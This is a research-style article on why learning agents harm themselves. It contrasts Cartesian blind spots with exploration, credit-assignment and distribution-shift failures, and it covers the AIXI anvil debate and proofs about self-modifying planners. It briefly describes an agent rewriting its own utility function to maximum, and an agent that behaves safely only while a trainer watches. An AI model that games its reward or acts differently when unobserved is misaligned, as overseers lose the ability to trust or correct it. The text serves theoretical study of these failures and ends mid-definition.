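# Agents that harm themselves: telling a Cartesian blind spot from failures of exploration, credit assignment and generalization

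## Agents that harm themselves and four explanations of it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate computers. An agent can damage itself, as when a robot drives into water or a program deletes its own files. Self-damage is a lasting loss in an agent's ability to choose, act, sense, remember or learn, caused by the agent's own action. Researchers disagree about why an agent would do this, and particularly about whether some agents do it because they cannot represent themselves as part of the world they act on.

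*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a very small example that illustrates most of the problem. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent loses 1 point per step, and a round lasts at most 100 steps. Reaching a gold coin earns 50 points and ends the round. A flask of whisky stands on the way to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points and does not end the round, but it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9.

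Drinking lowers the agent's total score. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, a drunk agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.225. Its net progress is therefore 0.1 cells per step. Covering four cells takes about 40 steps instead of 4, though walls alter the figure, so the agent gains 5 points from the drink and loses about 36 from the extra steps.

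### The loop between agent and environment

The flask grid is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Learning changes the policy so that it collects more reward in the long run.

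The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. So in the flask grid the state must record whether the agent is drunk as well as its position, because a drunk agent and a sober one on the same cell have very different prospects. Leike and colleagues give the agent this information.

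The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards to come, in which later rewards often count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The grid itself does not discount, but Leike and colleagues trained their agents on it with γ = 0.99, so a coin 40 steps away counts for about two thirds of its undiscounted value. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. An action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Many learning algorithms estimate action values from experience and pick the action with the highest estimate. For such an algorithm, the problem with the flask is that one of these estimates is too high.

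### The Cartesian boundary

In this loop, the agent sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between it and the environment. The assumed line between the two is called the Cartesian boundary, a name that recalls Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives examples of events that would violate it. A psychedelic mushroom changes the computations its eater thinks with, as well as what the eater senses. A more drastic example is an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. Neither could happen in a strictly Cartesian universe, where the world can only send the agent information. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the common formal version, in which the agent and environment are two separate idealized computers that exchange messages.

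For most purposes, the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment does no harm. In chess, for example, no move can directly alter the program that is playing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes clean separation as the typical assumption of reinforcement learning with a single agent.

Where to draw the line between agent and environment is partly the designer's choice. Engineers usually count a robot's motors and sensors as environment, although they sit inside its body. In the flask grid, this choice changes the value of the drink. Suppose the gold is 5 steps away through the flask and 7 steps away around it. Walking around yields 50 − 7 = 43 points. If the drunken randomness counts as part of the environment, like a slipperiness that sets in after the drink, drinking yields about 5 + 50 − 41 = 14, and the best policy is to walk around. If the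 randomness counts as part of the agent, the environment still carries out every move it receives, and the best conceivable behavior after the drink is to go straight to the gold. Drinking then yields 5 + 50 − 5 = 50, and the best policy is to drink. The physical events are the same in both descriptions, but the second assumes behavior that the agent can no longer produce after drinking.

Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) found the same dependence in a more ordinary setting. Programs that learn to play video games commonly shrink the screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player, and the optimal values generally differ between the two. Jiang's minimal example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a learner that cannot tell them apart and predicts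 0.5 for both. The prediction is exactly right if one describes this as a single situation with a random reward, but wrong in each situation if one describes it as two. Under the second description, the average reward guaranteed by a standard theorem falls from 0.5 to −0.5, though the learner and its data have not changed. Jiang concludes that the choice of boundary affects many proofs about learning algorithms, but that many of the algorithms themselves do not depend on it.

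That is somewhat reassuring, but applying it to the flask requires further argument, because Jiang's example concerns the agent's inputs and the flask interferes with its outputs. With the flask, the action the policy chose (the intended action) can differ from the action that took place (the executed action). A learner that records intended actions may learn something different from one that records executed actions.

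### Agents inside their environment

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, so the environment can alter or destroy it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) popularized the term in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. *Embedded Agency* introduces the idea through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and she can change or break the parts she thinks with.

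Demski and Garrabrant list four traits of an agent like Emmy. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The purest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist whose policy cannot be overwritten by any event in the environment.

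By the standards of this list, the agent in the flask grid is barely embedded. Its program runs on a computer outside the grid, and the grid can alter only one number in it. This limits what the example can teach us about Emmy, but it also makes the example useful. Because the grid can damage the agent in only one way, we can ask fairly precisely why the agent drank.

### The same drink, explained four ways

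Suppose an observer watches a trained agent step onto the flask, collect its 5 points and blunder about until the round ends.

Perhaps the agent had never drunk from the flask before. The flask was in the grid throughout training, but the agent found another route to the gold early on and kept to it. Its estimate of the value of drinking was still the one the programmer had set at the start, or a guess generalized from neighboring cells, and eventually that estimate was higher than those for the other actions. This is an exploration failure because the agent never tried the harmful action, or tried it too seldom to learn from it. A few more drinks would correct the estimate, which is possible if the grid resets every round but not if the first mistake destroys the agent.

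Or perhaps the agent had drunk hundreds of times. It gains the 5 points immediately but loses points one at a time over the following dozens of steps, and each loss directly follows some other move. If the agent also has no record of whether it is drunk, it may well conclude that the cells beyond the flask are bad. It has experienced the harm but has not linked it to the action that caused it, which is a credit-assignment failure.

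Another possible explanation is that the training grid contained no flask. Suppose it contained harmless apples worth 5 points each, and the agent learned to pick them up. When it meets a flask in the test, it picks that up too. More exploration during training could not have helped, because there was no flask to find. In this case the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it faces in the test. Leike and colleagues test for distribution shift in a separate grid, where the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge that is one cell higher or lower in the test than in training.

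In the remaining explanation, a Cartesian blind spot, none of the other three causes is present. The agent has drunk often, the losses follow quickly, its observations show that it is drunk, and the test grid is the training grid. It still drinks, because it evaluates actions as if its own decision-making could not change. It can learn any fact about walls and coins, but it cannot represent that its later choices will no longer be carried out after it drinks. In the arithmetic above, it keeps expecting 50 points and receiving about 14, and further rounds do not correct the expectation. The missing skill is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call naturalized induction, the learning of world-models that include the learner.

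Only this last case is a Cartesian blind spot, meaning a failure to account for effects on the agent's own machinery that persists even when the agent has the experience, timely feedback and familiar conditions to learn about them. But a network that is too small for the task or training that stopped too early could also cause a failure under these conditions, and neither has anything to do with the self. So the failure must also be specific to self-damage. Imagine a patch of ice that gives 5 points and makes every later move slip just as often as the whisky does. An agent that steps on the ice as readily as it drinks the whisky is bad at hazards of this kind in general. A Cartesian blind spot would be a better explanation if the agent learned to avoid the ice but never learned to avoid the whisky.

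### What a single act can and cannot reveal

All four explanations lead to the same sequence of moves and rewards, so we can't use that sequence to tell which is correct. A fifth possibility is that the agent harms itself by accident. Leike and colleagues set the exploration rate for one of their algorithms at 0.2 before the agent drinks, so an agent whose policy always steers around the flask will still sometimes land on it while exploring.

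*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) makes a similar point about optimizers, systems that search for ways to achieve an objective. Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, not on what it accomplishes. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very effectively, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Whether an agent represents changes to itself likewise depends on its internal workings. Behavior can still provide evidence about the cause if we compare what the agent does under different conditions. The explanations are all consistent with a single drink, but they predict different behavior if an experimenter first forces the agent to drink a hundred times, makes the penalty immediate, or puts flasks into the training grid.

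An agent may also foresee the damage and accept it. If the flask's reward rises from 5 points to 40, drinking yields about 49 points and walking around it yields 43, so a perfectly informed agent drinks. Heavy discounting has the same effect with the original rewards. If each step halves the weight of later rewards, gold seven steps away counts for less than 1 point, so the agent prefers 5 points now. Neither agent has a blind spot, since each has taken the damage into account. One would expect an agent with ordinary goals and some patience to avoid the damage. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a damaged agent is less able to achieve whatever it aims at, so agents that take their own vulnerability into account will act to protect themselves.

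However, an agent can have a blind spot even if it can predict the damage to itself. It might correctly predict its own staggering when queried, but choose actions by a formula that doesn't use the prediction. This meets the definition of a blind spot because the agent's choices don't take the damage into account.

### Two rival views, and a third

On one view, the Cartesian blind spot is an artifact of certain mathematical models, above all AIXI, and does not appear in agents that people train. Jiang's result gives this view some initial support, since drawing a boundary between agent and environment in a diagram need not change the algorithm. The view would be false if trained agents with enough experience, prompt feedback and familiar conditions still took self-damaging actions while avoiding a matched external hazard. A matched hazard acts on the world outside the agent but is equal in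 reward, delay, visibility and reversibility.

The opposing view holds that the blind spot is a practical obstacle. On this view, trained agents do worse on self-damage than on equally hard external hazards, and ordinary training does not remove the gap. Its supporters can point out that every real agent is a program on a physical computer, and that in the flask grid an agent using one common learning rule kept drinking, while an agent using a close variant learned not to. The view fails if there is no gap once the hazards match in difficulty, or if the gap closes with more of the same training. The second outcome would count against both views, because trained agents would have shown the blind spot but it would not have been much of an obstacle.

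*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian agency" for the way engineers build agents out of language models, with a core that predicts text inside a separate runtime that handles tools and control. The paper associates this design with a bottleneck between the two parts. Calling an agent Cartesian in this sense describes its architecture, and experiments are needed to determine whether agents with that architecture neglect damage to themselves.

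Demski and Garrabrant take a third position in their closing remarks, where they present embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle. They argue that the basic concepts of agency do not transfer well from Alexei to Emmy, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts are in a bad position, whatever then goes wrong. In most cases, they write, they are not trying to connect their research problems directly to specific failures. They do not imagine real systems failing because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and the blog version, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), makes the same point about systems that are "too Bayesian".

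No result from a flask grid could refute this position or do much to confirm it, but it does have some empirical content. Demski and Garrabrant also write that dualism is an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems become smarter", and that researchers are unlikely to clear up the conceptual difficulties just by building more capable systems. They add in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, with no understanding of any of this. A defender of the formal-artifact view could fairly quote that footnote, since training is also a brute-force search.

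## The dispute over AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, the idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known agent suspected of having a Cartesian blind spot. Nobody can build it, but people have argued for more than a decade about whether it would destroy itself. The argument is worth following because Hutter's definition is exact enough for both sides to refer to the same formula.

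At step t, AIXI sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it keeps a very long list of candidates. Each candidate ν is a program that takes in actions and gives probabilities for percepts. AIXI's overall prediction ξ is a weighted sum over the whole list:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

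The double bar separates what the environment produces from what the agent puts in. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so a candidate that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Candidates that predict badly lose weight as percepts arrive. AIXI then chooses

aₜ = argmax over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ, of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

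AIXI considers every possible future up to a last step m, adds up the rewards in each and weights each total by its probability. It works back from step m to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the action with the highest expected total reward at each step.

AIXI is missing from its own list because the candidates include actions only as inputs from outside, and because the formula puts a "max" in front of every future action. AIXI therefore assumes when it plans that it will still be choosing the best action at step m. The same assumption made the whisky worth 50 points in the flask grid.

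The other reason is that AIXI is too hard to compute. The list includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, getting closer the longer it runs. No program of that kind can find AIXI's best action. A world containing a computer that runs AIXI would be at least as hard to compute as AIXI itself, so no such world is on the list. AIXItl, a version that considers only programs with length at most l and running time at most t, has a similar problem. It needs on the order of t·2^l steps for each action, far more than the limit of t.

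### The anvil argument

Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. He reasoned that some hypothesis AIXI considers would predict a reward for the experiment, and that AIXI cannot represent an outside event that changes its own computations. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops the argument as a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and a defender named Xia.

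The critic grants that AIXI could learn a lot about its hardware. If engineers attach a scanner that reports the state of each transistor, AIXI will learn to predict the scanner's output. But it will still plan as though its later actions will follow from intact memories, because its formula computes them that way. Watching similar machines break won't help either. AIXI has no hypothesis that puts it in the same class as those machines, whereas a person who sees others die draws a conclusion about a class that includes themselves.

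Bensinger's more technical argument concerns simplicity. Two programs can agree on everything AIXI has seen so far, but after the anvil lands, one keeps producing percepts as before and the other stops. Bensinger argues that stopping is an extra rule, which makes the second program longer. If the rule adds ten bits, the odds against stopping are about 1,000 to 1. Experience before the anvil falls can't change these odds, because both programs predict it equally well.

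A reader of Bensinger's post disputed which program is shorter. After AIXI has learned for a long time, the shortest program that fits its camera images is presumably a simulation of the physical world plus a rule for reading off the camera's signal. This simulation already predicts that a crushed camera sends nothing, and predicting further images would take an extra rule. The objection looks sound for cameras and motors, but it is less convincing for the hardware that produces AIXI's choices, because none of the programs AIXI considers computes those choices.

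### Fatal mistakes, pain and souls

Other respondents set the formula aside and question whether the anvil has anything to do with self-representation. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake, whatever it believes about itself, and formal results on traps (states from which lost reward can never be recovered) support this. The reader who raised the objection about simplicity also remarked that their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by such mistakes if nobody had watched them.

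Bensinger agreed about the children, but answered that errors from too little data differ from errors from a biased starting point, and that AIXI is supposed to make only the first kind. Children grow out of dropping things on themselves, and the question is whether AIXI ever would. His distinction is close to the one between an exploration failure and a Cartesian blind spot. The reply about fatal mistakes explains why an agent might drop the first anvil on itself. If the agent remained reckless after a hundred informative near misses, that reply would not explain why.

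Another proposal is to give AIXI something like pain. Engineers could install sensors that lower the reward whenever the body is at risk. They would not have to explain to AIXI what its body is, because the signals would arrive long before AIXI had a model of what they meant, and it would learn to avoid them. Bensinger's critic raises three difficulties with training of this kind:

- Punishments teach AIXI what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include a danger they failed to foresee.
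- Small punishments near a cliff edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and AIXI may jump to find out.
- AIXI may notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, go to the edge unsupervised, and find that it was right.

A built-in damage sensor avoids the last difficulty because it is always present, but it doesn't solve the problem of the cliff with a possible reward at the bottom. Pain also makes the blind spot harder to diagnose. An agent that avoids anvils because near misses hurt may still evaluate its plans as if its later choices could not change.

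Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. According to the computer scientist Cole Wyeth, Hutter reasons that people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. Wyeth adds in a comment on Bensinger's post that Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person sees their own hand while writing.

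An obvious objection is that people who believed in souls also felt pain. People who cannot feel pain do suffer the kind of harm that the anvil stands for. Some go blind from poking themselves in the eye to get a reaction, or jump off a roof to impress their friends. Others walk on an injured foot until it turns septic and they lose the leg. Wyeth responded that pain-like rewards seem wise, and that without them engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware. He thought that a sufficiently smart and single-minded agent would not need such rewards once it knew enough.

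The rejoinder seriously weakens Hutter's analogy. So does the observation, made in the comments under Bensinger's post, that people who profess to have an immortal soul still wear helmets and go to the hospital. Their professed belief evidently doesn't guide them, so they are poor evidence about an agent that acts on all its beliefs. But the rejoinder also counts against the other side, because a correct view of oneself is not enough for safety. People who can't feel pain presumably know as well as anyone that they have brains and bodies, and some of them get badly hurt anyway.

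### Wyeth's recomputed history

Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about a gentler experiment. When a surgeon's electrodes change what a person does, the person can infer that thought is physical, and they disagreed about whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They eventually found that they had been using different definitions. The formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history that includes an action it would never have chosen. Interference with its brain produces histories of the second kind.

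Suppose AIXI chooses to raise its left arm, the electrode changes the command to "right", and the camera shows the right arm going up. In the most direct extension of the formula, AIXI's record contains the executed action, "right". The right arm rises as expected, so AIXI learns nothing about electrodes. Wyeth compares this version to someone who takes over the controller after watching a foolish friend play a video game. The person learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves.

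Wyeth's variant ignores the record of executed actions and reconstructs the intended ones:

1. It recalls the percepts it has received so far.
2. It computes the action AIXI would have chosen at the very start, a₁*.
3. It computes a₂*, the action AIXI would have chosen after a₁* and the first percept, and continues in this way up to the present.
4. It chooses its next action as AIXI would after this reconstructed history.

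The record now shows the right arm rising after "left" while the current was on. AIXI can explain this with the ordinary hypothesis that "left" moves the right arm whenever the current is on. One specialist had already given Bensinger a similar answer, arguing that an environment where one action starts to have the effect of another after step 718 is just another computable environment. This answer depends on AIXI remembering which action it intended, and the two definitions differ on whether it does.

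Wyeth's theorem makes the idea precise. Let μ be the real environment, and let f be the interference, a rule that gives the probability of each executed action b when the agent intends a. Wyeth defines a second environment, μ′, which receives the intended actions and applies the interference itself. Leaving out the dependence of f on earlier events, the definition is

μ′(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ b₁…bₜ) · f(b₁|a₁) · … · f(bₜ|aₜ)

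with the sum running over all sequences of executed actions. According to the theorem, the variant acting in μ under interference produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting in μ′ without interference. The expected rewards are therefore equal too. The proof is short. The variant's intentions depend only on its percepts, so for any given percepts they are the fixed sequence a₁*…aₜ*. Putting that sequence into the definition of μ′ and summing over the executed actions gives the same number on both sides.

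The theorem is a mathematical boundary swap: the physical events stay the same, but the damage is counted as part of the environment instead of the agent. If f is computable, μ′ is on AIXI's list of possible environments, so AIXI can learn about the interference the same way it would learn that a floor is slippery.

The argument that AIXI would avoid the anvil requires a further assumption about its training. Before giving AIXI powerful limbs, engineers must show it data about the outside world and tamper with its brain without harming it. The tampering obeys the laws of physics, so once AIXI has a good model of physics, it needs few extra bits to describe how physical events in its brain interfere with its actions. Hypotheses of this form gain weight, and they imply that crushing the brain would interfere with its actions permanently and perhaps leave it with zero reward forever. AIXI would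 then strongly prefer not to test this by crushing its brain. It would learn that its brain determines what happens to its choices, but would never come to believe that the choices themselves depend on its brain.

This last inference is informal, and Bensinger had anticipated a weak point in it. In his dialogue, Xia proposes such an education, beginning with a magnet on a fuse that slows the right arm. The critic replies that this will not achieve much if the tampering makes AIXI forget that it happened. The theorem has the same gap, because the interference f alters only actions, while the variant remembers its percepts and recomputes its intentions perfectly throughout. The theorem therefore covers self-damage to the ability to act, but not to the ability to remember or learn.

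Wyeth also leaves open how approximations of the variant would behave. An approximation given more computing power might class its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, but he could not prove this.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The variant keeps AIXI's dualism and works around it, while joint AIXI removes part of it by treating actions and percepts as a single sequence that one program may explain. Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove that it does in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

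The environment is about as simple as possible. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is a copy of the action just taken. Yet for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict the reward reliably. The probability it gives the correct next percept is infinitely often below 1 by at least a fixed margin, and the probability it gives the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same sequence stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence, so a program that predicts the actions well gains influence over the prediction of percepts.

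Wyeth and Hutter then rescaled joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1. In every deterministic environment, the probability that the rescaled version assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

In both results, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about them, so they considered the worst case. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that misleads it. Nobody knows whether it behaves well under its own actions, even in reasonable environments. The copying result is therefore weak evidence for the anvil argument. It shows that a predictor can fail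 when an adversary picks the actions, and it involves no damage to the agent.

### Death as lost probability

The rescaling was necessary because AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Some programs on its list run forever without producing another percept, and no general procedure can weed them out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die:

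L = 1 − Σ ν(eₜ | history, aₜ)

If the possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they add up to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is the chance of death at this step. Death here means that percepts end, and so do actions, because a policy needs a percept to respond to. AIXI can therefore represent an end to its experience, contrary to the strongest versions of the anvil argument. Wyeth pointed this out in a comment on Bensinger's post and added that an ending can be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

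The formula given earlier counts only futures that last until step m. Martin and colleagues use a version that also counts rewards collected before an early end. They prove that, for an agent maximizing this value, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death, because staying alive is worth more than 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the same agent seek death, because 0 is now the best it can get. Like the agent that drinks for 40 points, it foresees the damage and accepts it. In standard reinforcement learning without lost probability, subtracting a constant would not change the agent's preferences.

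AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out considering two worlds equally likely: one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, and an otherwise identical one that never does. After surviving 20 steps, it favors the safe world by about 8 to 1, since 0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12. Only its death could count in favor of the dangerous world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, however dangerous the environment is. In their words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", because it may still expect death from actions it has never taken. If it always stays back from a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

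A robot that has survived a dozen falls might become careless for the same reason. Its carelessness would look like a Cartesian blind spot, but the cause would be selection in the data, because an agent with one life only sees the histories in which it survived. An agent with a perfectly accurate picture of its own hardware could make the same mistake if it was uncertain about the risks.

Lost probability also need not be interpreted as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing share as total ignorance about what comes next. They compute values with Choquet integrals, a tool for probabilities that are only partly specified, and recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. On either interpretation, the missing probability carries no information about hardware. A program that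 stops producing output amounts to a prediction that everything ends, as Bensinger remarked, rather than a prediction that the world goes on without AIXI. Whether AIXI would expect its percepts to stop after an anvil falls on it still depends on its evidence.

### Agents that predict themselves

Several later designs give the agent hypotheses about itself. Reflective AIXI expands AIXI's list of possible environments to include programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what such programs will do and randomizes when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its environments, so its list includes worlds that contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computing power and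 leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future actions and plans only one step ahead, so it does not have to assume that every later action will be the best one. However, it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges the two sets of beliefs. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, including their own policies. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, and the paper constructs a class of universes for which this condition holds.

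Self-prediction does not guarantee sensible behavior, however. For any deterministic policy and environment, there are starting beliefs under which a self-predicting agent expects to do best by following that policy. It may treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, and so never collect the evidence that would correct that belief. Such an agent could avoid a harmless anvil forever, or keep following a harmful routine. The paper lists safe self-modification among its open problems.

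### From ideal agents to trained networks

Martin and colleagues caution that the computable agents people build may behave differently from the agents in their theorems. One difference is that AIXI learns from a single unbroken history, while developers usually train a network on many separate episodes. An episode that ends in the agent's destruction can still change the network's weights, so the network, unlike AIXI, can learn from deaths. The drift toward overconfidence should then disappear, unless the developers discard the episodes that ended badly.

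The proof that AIXI is absent from its own hypotheses does not carry over to trained networks. It depends on AIXI being harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, whereas a trained network is an ordinary program. A network cannot contain a complete simulation of itself and its surroundings, but it does not need one to avoid an anvil. It only needs to predict that its arm will not move after the anvil falls, or to have learned that the action leads to low reward.

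*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that versions of AIXI that explore more actively can be provably optimal in the long run and still incapacitate themselves, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything. The paper also compares its self-predicting agents to foundation models, large networks that learn to predict actions and observations in one stream. However, it expects any practical approximation to violate the condition on which its convergence results depend. The resemblance is therefore a reason to test foundation models for self-prediction, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

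The results that don't assume unlimited computing power are the most likely to transfer. If destruction ends an episode and nothing follows, adding a constant to the reward for each step can turn an agent that avoids destruction into one that seeks it, whether the agent is AIXI or a small network. Experimenters comparing self-damage with an external hazard therefore have to make sure that both end the episode or neither does. A version of Wyeth's theorem also holds for any deterministic policy, which is a reason to check whether a trained system records intended or executed actions. How much this choice matters depends on the learning rule, and the answer can be proved for two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa.

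## Proofs about which learning rules take self-damage into account

A simpler case, in which the agent has nothing to learn, makes the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa easier to follow. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied a planner that knows exactly how each of its actions would change it. They found that one term in the formula for the value of an action determines whether such a planner would make changes that harm it.

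Each action in their model both does something in the world and specifies the policy the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that keeps choosing its current policy stays as it is. The model covers both deliberate reprogramming and accidents. One of their examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which amounts to installing a worse policy.

### Planners that ignore changes to themselves

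Let u be the utility of the next step and V the expected discounted utility of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways to value an action:

Ignorant: Q = E[u + γ · V(present policy)]

Realistic: Q = E[u + γ · V(policy the action installs)]

An ignorant agent evaluates the future as though its present policy would stay in charge whatever it does. It provably assigns equal value to two plans that take the same actions in the world but install different policies at one step, because the formula uses the present policy for all later actions in both plans and, by assumption, neither the utilities nor the percepts depend on the modification itself. The agent is therefore indifferent between damaging itself and staying intact, and may do either. The paper lists self-damage as the main risk for agents of this type.

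The agent is indifferent between the damaging plan and the safe plan only when both give the same reward. An agent ignorant of the damage would choose the damaging plan for even a fraction of a point more, and the whisky gives 5 points.

If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every later policy it installs picks actions that are just as good by the agent's original utility function. The proof shows step by step that installing a worse policy lowers the value of the action that installs it, so an optimal agent never takes that action. The guarantee covers only the histories the agent goes through. It is stronger than an earlier proposition by Bill Hibbard, which established that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. That proposition is also true of ignorant agents, so it doesn't distinguish the two types.

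There is also a hedonistic agent, which judges each future by the utility function it will have by then, so its best strategy is to rewrite that function to always return the maximum. This changes the agent's goal rather than reducing its abilities, so it matters less here.

"Ignorant" describes the formula an agent optimizes, not necessarily what the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, but that an agent could also have a world-model that includes self-modification and still optimize the ignorant formula. The agent described earlier, which predicts its own staggering and drinks anyway, does this.

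The theorems assume that the agent already knows what each action will do to it, and the paper lists learning about those consequences as a next step. The theorems also don't apply directly to Q-learning or Sarsa. Both change their behavior as they learn, but this isn't self-modification in the paper's framework, because the same fixed program always maps the whole history to an action.

### Small errors that grow

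Perfect optimization turns out to be essential to the guarantee for realistic agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices at the start fall short of the best possible expected utility by at most ε. With utilities between 0 and 1 per step, the expected loss from step t onward, measured at step t, can be as large as

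min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

This is because a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at step 1 can tolerate a much larger one later. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.27 at step 100. By about step 690 it reaches 100, the most utility the agent can lose. Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem about realistic agents.

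By contrast, the worst-case loss from errors of knowledge doesn't grow over time. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ) at any time. For an error of 0.001 and the same γ, the bound is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 690. Tětek and colleagues prove similar constant bounds for wrong beliefs about the environment and for discounting too heavily. They prove these results for worst cases and don't expect every slightly imperfect agent to fail badly. Their model is also still dualistic, with self-modification as a special kind of action.

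This result makes self-damage harder to diagnose. An agent can use the realistic formula, foresee the damage correctly, and still wreck itself at a late step because the loss hardly counted when it made its plan. From the outside, it looks like an agent that doesn't take damage to itself into account. A longer planning horizon would help this agent, whereas one that didn't foresee the damage would stay indifferent to it at any horizon.

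An agent can also damage its ability to learn. Standard learning theory guarantees that, given enough examples, a learner will probably be approximately right, whatever distribution the examples come from. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that such guarantees survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the learner could ever switch to, taken together. Capacity is roughly the variety of patterns a family of models can fit. A learner that keeps giving itself more flexible models can therefore lose the guarantee, even if each upgrade seemed sensible.

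### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped the assumption that the agent knows how its actions will change it. Their agents learn by trial and error in a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a), reward function R(s, a) and discount factor γ, and one further ingredient, the action-selection function:

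P_A(a | π, s) = probability that action a takes place in state s when the policy is π

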